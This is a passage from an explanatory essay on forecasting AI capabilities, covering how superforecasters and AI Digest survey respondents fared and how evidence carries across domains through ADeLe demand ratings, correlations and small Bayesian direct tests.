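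The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about 30 times the real amount. The same people can therefore underestimate progress in one domain and overestimate it in another, so we can't correct all their forecasts by moving every date in the same direction.

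Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which such a rule tends to predict well, so this doesn't show that extending trends works better than expert judgment for forecasting AI in particular.

### One year ahead

Forecasts over a single year have been much better. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most followed AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

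| Measure | Before | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
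| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

In this survey, respondents' forecasts for mathematics were almost exactly right, though partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so respondents who answered late had a much easier question. Coding improved more slowly than respondents expected, while cybersecurity and computer use improved faster. Across the five benchmarks, respondents did not consistently overestimate or underestimate AI progress.

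The cybersecurity error also came partly from respondents' predictions about companies' behaviour, which has little to do with the models' ability. Many of those who explained their answers thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at these contests might look dangerous.

Respondents did misjudge one domain outside the benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for models acting autonomously, and only a 30% chance that it would raise the level for biological and similar weapons from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. Epoch AI thinks the 30% forecast was too low mainly because respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. The difference between 30% and 65% isn't a clean measure of that underestimate,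 since the thresholds were different.

### Revenue, adoption and jobs

These same enthusiasts, who were roughly right about benchmarks, underestimated the AI companies' revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Respondents typically assumed faster growth, a tripling, but even that would have given only $19 billion from the correct year-end figure of about $6.4 billion. Cotra, who finished third of the 421, also forecast revenue much too low, according to her own review on Planned Obsolescence.

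They made the opposite mistake on public concern, expecting about three times as many worried Americans as there were. Since these two errors about AI's effects on society differ in direction, they don't support the conclusion that benchmark forecasts are reliable and real-world effects always lag behind them. Revenue is also a poor measure of automation, since companies can pay for AI that helps their staff without replacing anyone.

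Hardly any forecasts about jobs have been scored. The earliest date the 2016 survey gives for a job is 2027, for truck drivers. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the share of new recruits at 15 big technology companies who have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected that share to stay close to its current low level. The forecasts are for 2026, 2030 and 2040, so it will take years to find out whether the experts were right.

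Adoption depends on more than ability, and at least one member of the panel takes this into account. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. He expected driverless cars to spread more slowly than the average expert predicted, because companies have to satisfy regulators city by city. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the 2026 AI Digest survey, which again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Organisers can score the forecasts once the year is over.

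### Why did people expect mathematics to take so long?

The surveys by Grace and colleagues collected dates and probabilities without asking for reasons, so we don't know why respondents put mathematics last. Some may have noticed that models at the time were bad at mathematics, and others may have guessed. They may also have made the familiar mistake of assuming that what few people can do is hard for machines, but they weren't simply ranking tasks by how rare the skill is, because they put wiring a house later than writing a hit song.

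In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts to estimate, with reasons, the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. Its *Wave 2* (2025) gives medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Riemann proof came little more than a year later. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this one outcome doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it counts in favor of the quarter who gave at least 50% by 2030.

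The experts disagreed about how much AI's success on olympiad problems showed about its prospects on Millennium problems. Those with high forecasts pointed to the recent olympiad gold medals and argued that mathematics suits AI because its results are verifiable. Those with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for a whole career. Several thought that current models could only match patterns and that a solution would need new concepts. They were right that the two kinds of problem are very different, but that difference held AI back for less time than they expected.

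A low forecast can be misleading even when it comes with reasons. Many of the doubters mentioned that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made it almost impossible to confirm a solution by 2027 or 2030. The 10% forecast may therefore partly reflect how long the prize committee would take to confirm a solution.

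## How should evidence be carried from one domain to another?

A clearer definition of success would have separated the experts' doubts about AI and the Millennium problems from their doubts about the prize committee. The procedure below therefore starts by defining success, and is meant to avoid the main errors of the sceptics and boosters.

Suppose that a publisher admires a model's fiction and wonders whether the model could check the facts in its history books.

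1. State the target task and the standard of success. "Good at history" is too vague. The publisher might require the model to find every serious error in a chapter with at most two false alarms, and to manage this for 90% of chapters.
2. List what the task demands. Fact-checking takes knowledge of history, close attention to a long text and a sense of what one doesn't know. It takes very little inventive language.
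3. Find measured tasks with similar demands. Tests of factual recall, web research and reading long documents are all closer to fact-checking than tests of fiction are.
4. Use correlations from a single cohort, because figures that pool old and new models exaggerate how closely abilities go together.
5. Check the level against people. The best model of its cohort may still be far worse than a professional fact-checker.
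6. Adjust for data, checkability and investment, which strongly influence where training improves a model. If no developer has trained for this kind of work, the publisher should lower its estimate or at least widen the range.
7. Test the target directly, if possible.
8. Write down what would change the estimate, such as a new training method or another publisher's trial. Without such a note, it is easy to explain away a wrong forecast.

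A publisher that already knows the errors in some old manuscripts can go almost straight to a direct test, though the first two steps still help it choose which chapters to test.

A jagged model can look brilliant or useless depending on which results count. According to *On Jaggedness* (2026), a model's best performance matters most when one success is enough, and its worst matters most when a single failure, such as a chatbot's bad conversation with a vulnerable user, can do terrible harm. The essay also warns against judging progress by worst-case performance, because by the time a very jagged model is at least as good as people at everything, it will be far better than them at most things.

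### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

People usually judge by intuition which tasks are alike, and their intuitions come from experience with people. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), the fullest attempt to replace intuition with measurement. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

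ADeLe describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven measure general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five measure kinds of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale has a rubric with examples for every level from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above. GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's.

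The researchers wanted level 4 to mean much the same on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10 can meet a level 2 demand, one in 100 a level 3 demand, and one in 1,000 a level 4 demand. They based this on education statistics and their own judgment rather than on testing thousands of people, so it gives only a rough comparison with human ability.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plot the model's success rate at each level of the scale. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If the set had contained many copies of the hardest questions, its overall success rate would have fallen below 40%,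 but its ability would still have been 4.3.

The model's 18 abilities make up its profile, which evaluators can compare with the demands of a new task. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability, 2, is below the 4 required.

The ratings also show why a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it demands. In a later note, the ADeLe Team compares what the designers of 14 benchmarks set out to measure with what the benchmarks appear to measure, based on the ratings. Nine of the 14 get a validity score of 0%, which seems to mean no overlap. The test is strict, because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it covers a range of difficulty on that ability. Still, Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one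 "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, so knowing that a model reasons well is of little use without knowing how hard the reasoning was.

### How accurate are ADeLe's predictions?

The researchers train a separate statistical model for each AI model. It estimates that AI model's probability of success on a question from the question's 18 demands and how hard the answer is to guess.

They measure accuracy mainly with AUROC, the probability that the forecast gave the AI model a higher chance of success on a question it got right than on one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect forecast 1. The table gives averages for 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

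| Basis of the forecast | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The AI model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These averages come from the 2025 preprint. The 2026 note gives figures for individual models on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and they differ from the preprint's by less than 0.01.

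ADeLe did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but it did better on unfamiliar ones, which are the ones that matter for cross-domain inference. Its probabilities were also better calibrated on unfamiliar benchmarks, differing from actual success rates by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. That is accurate enough to estimate how many of 1,000 tasks a model will complete, even if it is often unclear which ones.

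Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to come from their AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on new questions from *familiar* tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.84. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

ADeLe's biggest limitation is its choice of questions. The researchers needed answers that a computer could grade, so they left out tasks that require long passages or have several valid answers. This excludes fiction and most open-ended research, where a good method of prediction would be especially useful. ADeLe also covers only text and has few very hard questions. The shortage of hard questions may be why prediction accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks fell further for OpenAI's o1, from 0.85 to 0.71, than for GPT-4o, from 0.88 to 0.83. It probably matters more for the models of late 2026,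 which are much stronger than o1.

The ADeLe Team criticises METR's time horizon for using only one dimension, and the Epoch Capabilities Index for having a scale that shifts as new models and benchmarks are added. A model's ADeLe profile has the advantage of depending only on that model's answers, but the team's note doesn't directly compare the methods' predictions. A strong general factor is also compatible with a jagged profile, though the team calls it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged.

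### Asking workers what their jobs demand

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to ordinary jobs. The researchers asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their work, then divide 100 points among the abilities each activity needed. They matched the answers with ability profiles of six models from Google and OpenAI.

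Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, largely because nearly every activity relied on the same core of memory, planning and language. Someone choosing among these six models would learn little from the detailed profiles if they already knew which model was strongest overall.

The ranking also depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a task needs two abilities equally, and one model has levels of 16 and 1 while another has levels of 5 and 3. The first model has the higher average, but the second is the better choice if the weaker ability limits the result. Prunty and colleagues used a compromise between averaging the levels and using only the lower one, and found that their rankings changed little under other reasonable choices.

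The points show how *important* an ability is to a job, not how much of it the job requires. The scores can therefore rank models but can't give a probability of success, and Prunty and colleagues say the scores don't replace a pilot test. The employees also described how people do the work. Programmers rely heavily on planning, for example, but a model may write the same program in another way.

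### From a writing score to another ability

Suppose that the publisher has nothing to go on except writing scores, and that the model is 2 standard deviations above its peers in writing. If scores in both domains follow normal distributions and correlate at r, then

expected target score = 2 × r

in standard deviations above the peers' average. The actual score varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

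| Correlation | Expected score | Spread | Chance of being more than 1 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 47% |
| 0.87 | 1.74 | 0.49 | 93% |

The expected score is always less than 2, because some of the model's lead in writing is specific to writing or due to luck. A bad writer's expected score is also closer to average than its writing score. With a correlation of 0.47, a model 2 standard deviations below its peers in writing still has a 14% chance of being above average at the target.

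Schapiro and colleagues found both correlations between two writing tests and MMLU-Pro, so they are only stand-ins for the unknown correlation between writing and fact-checking. They are also uncertain. Across the 95% interval around the 0.47, the chance in the last column ranges from 17% to 79%. If the 0.87 fell to 0.6 within a single cohort, the chance would drop from 93% to 60%.

Even an accurate correlation would only rank the model among its peers. To compare it with people, suppose that the peers average 40 points on a fact-checking test, with a standard deviation of 8, and that professionals average 60. The model would need to score 2.5 standard deviations above its peers' average to match the average professional. It has about a 4% chance of doing so with the weaker correlation and 6% with the stronger one. The stronger correlation is much better evidence that the model leads its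 peers, but it only slightly raises the chance that the model matches a professional.

Using several scores is better than using one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five scores could predict the rest of a model's published results with a median error of 3.9 points. The five were from MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1, a programming contest and two tests of expert knowledge. They chose these five using the same data they used to measure the error, so the error on new data may be larger. Predictions were more reliable when the data included similar models and similar benchmarks, preferably recent ones. For a new kind of model doing a new kind of task, the data would include neither.

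### What 20 direct tests add

A small direct test can be more informative than a long argument about correlations. Suppose the publisher starts with almost no idea of the model's success rate. It can express this as a Beta(2,2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Each success in the test adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second.

The publisher samples 20 chapters, and the model meets the standard on 12. The distribution becomes Beta(14,10), so the estimate is 14/24, or 58%, and the standard deviation falls to 0.10. There is a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 39% and 77%. The publisher can be confident that the model falls short of the required 90%. If the requirement were only 60%, the publisher still wouldn't know whether the model met it. Halving the standard deviation again would take about 95 chapters in all.

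The cross-domain evidence can serve as the starting point, and direct results should gradually outweigh it. If it suggested a success rate of 75%, and the publisher trusted it as much as ten direct tests, the estimate would be 65% after 12 successes in 20 tests and 61% after 120 in 200.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend this kind of calculation for small tests, though with a flat starting distribution, which would give 59% here. The usual error bar, √[p(1 − p)/n], is zero when a model passes every test, as if its success rate were known exactly. A Beta(2,2) starting distribution instead gives an estimate of 92% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points after 20 successes in 20 tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual 95% intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions, containing the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

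### When direct tests mislead

The calculation treats the 20 chapters as independent. If they come from four books, and the model does much better on some books than on others, they provide less information than 20 independent chapters would. With five chapters per book and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same book, they provide only about as much information as seven independent chapters.

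The sample may also differ from the real work. Published books are convenient for testing because their errors are known, but the model may have read the corrections in training. A publisher might also unintentionally choose short, tidy chapters. Rating the demands of both the sampled and the real chapters would help reveal such a difference, so ADeLe's approach is still useful even when direct testing is possible.

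The test also has to use the same harness as the real work. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness can move a benchmark score by more than five points, which is larger than the typical error of their predictions.

Small test sets are least reliable for detecting rare failures. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the publisher would need about 300 tests without a failure. Twenty good results should not reassure the publisher much if one missed libel could ruin it.

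### Models that nobody has built yet

Sometimes the only available evidence comes from another domain. A direct test may be too dangerous or take years to produce a result, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how forecasts from one cohort to the next can fail. The researchers tried to predict models' performance on hard questions from their correct answers to easy ones. They had a language model compare pairs of solutions for signs of greater ability, then used models from the previous half-year to convert its judgments into scores. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that new models were as good as the average old one. The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity.

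The method failed badly on mathematics in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length entered the data. The error was 0.24 for three older-style models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability the method underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a standard curve with a slope of 1, if the method gave one of these reasoning models a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the model's real chance would have been 89% to 95%.

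A large improvement alone was not enough to cause such a failure. In the main tests, errors were no larger for models far ahead of the previous cohort. But the reasoning models solved problems in a new way, so the old link between how a solution looked and how able the model was no longer held. These researchers could study the new models' solutions, whereas forecasters of future models cannot.

A forecaster can also overlook a task altogether. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, and it includes neither programming nor mathematics. This omission is one of his reasons for distrusting extrapolation to tasks that models can't yet do.

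One way to allow for such surprises is to forecast separately whether training methods will change. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether the models of 2028 will choose good research questions. She might give this a 20% chance if developers keep their present methods and a 70% chance if they find a way to train on slow, uncertain feedback. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that they find one, her overall forecast is 35% (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7). If a developer then announces such a method and it works, her forecast should rise to about 70% before anyone has tested a model on research questions.
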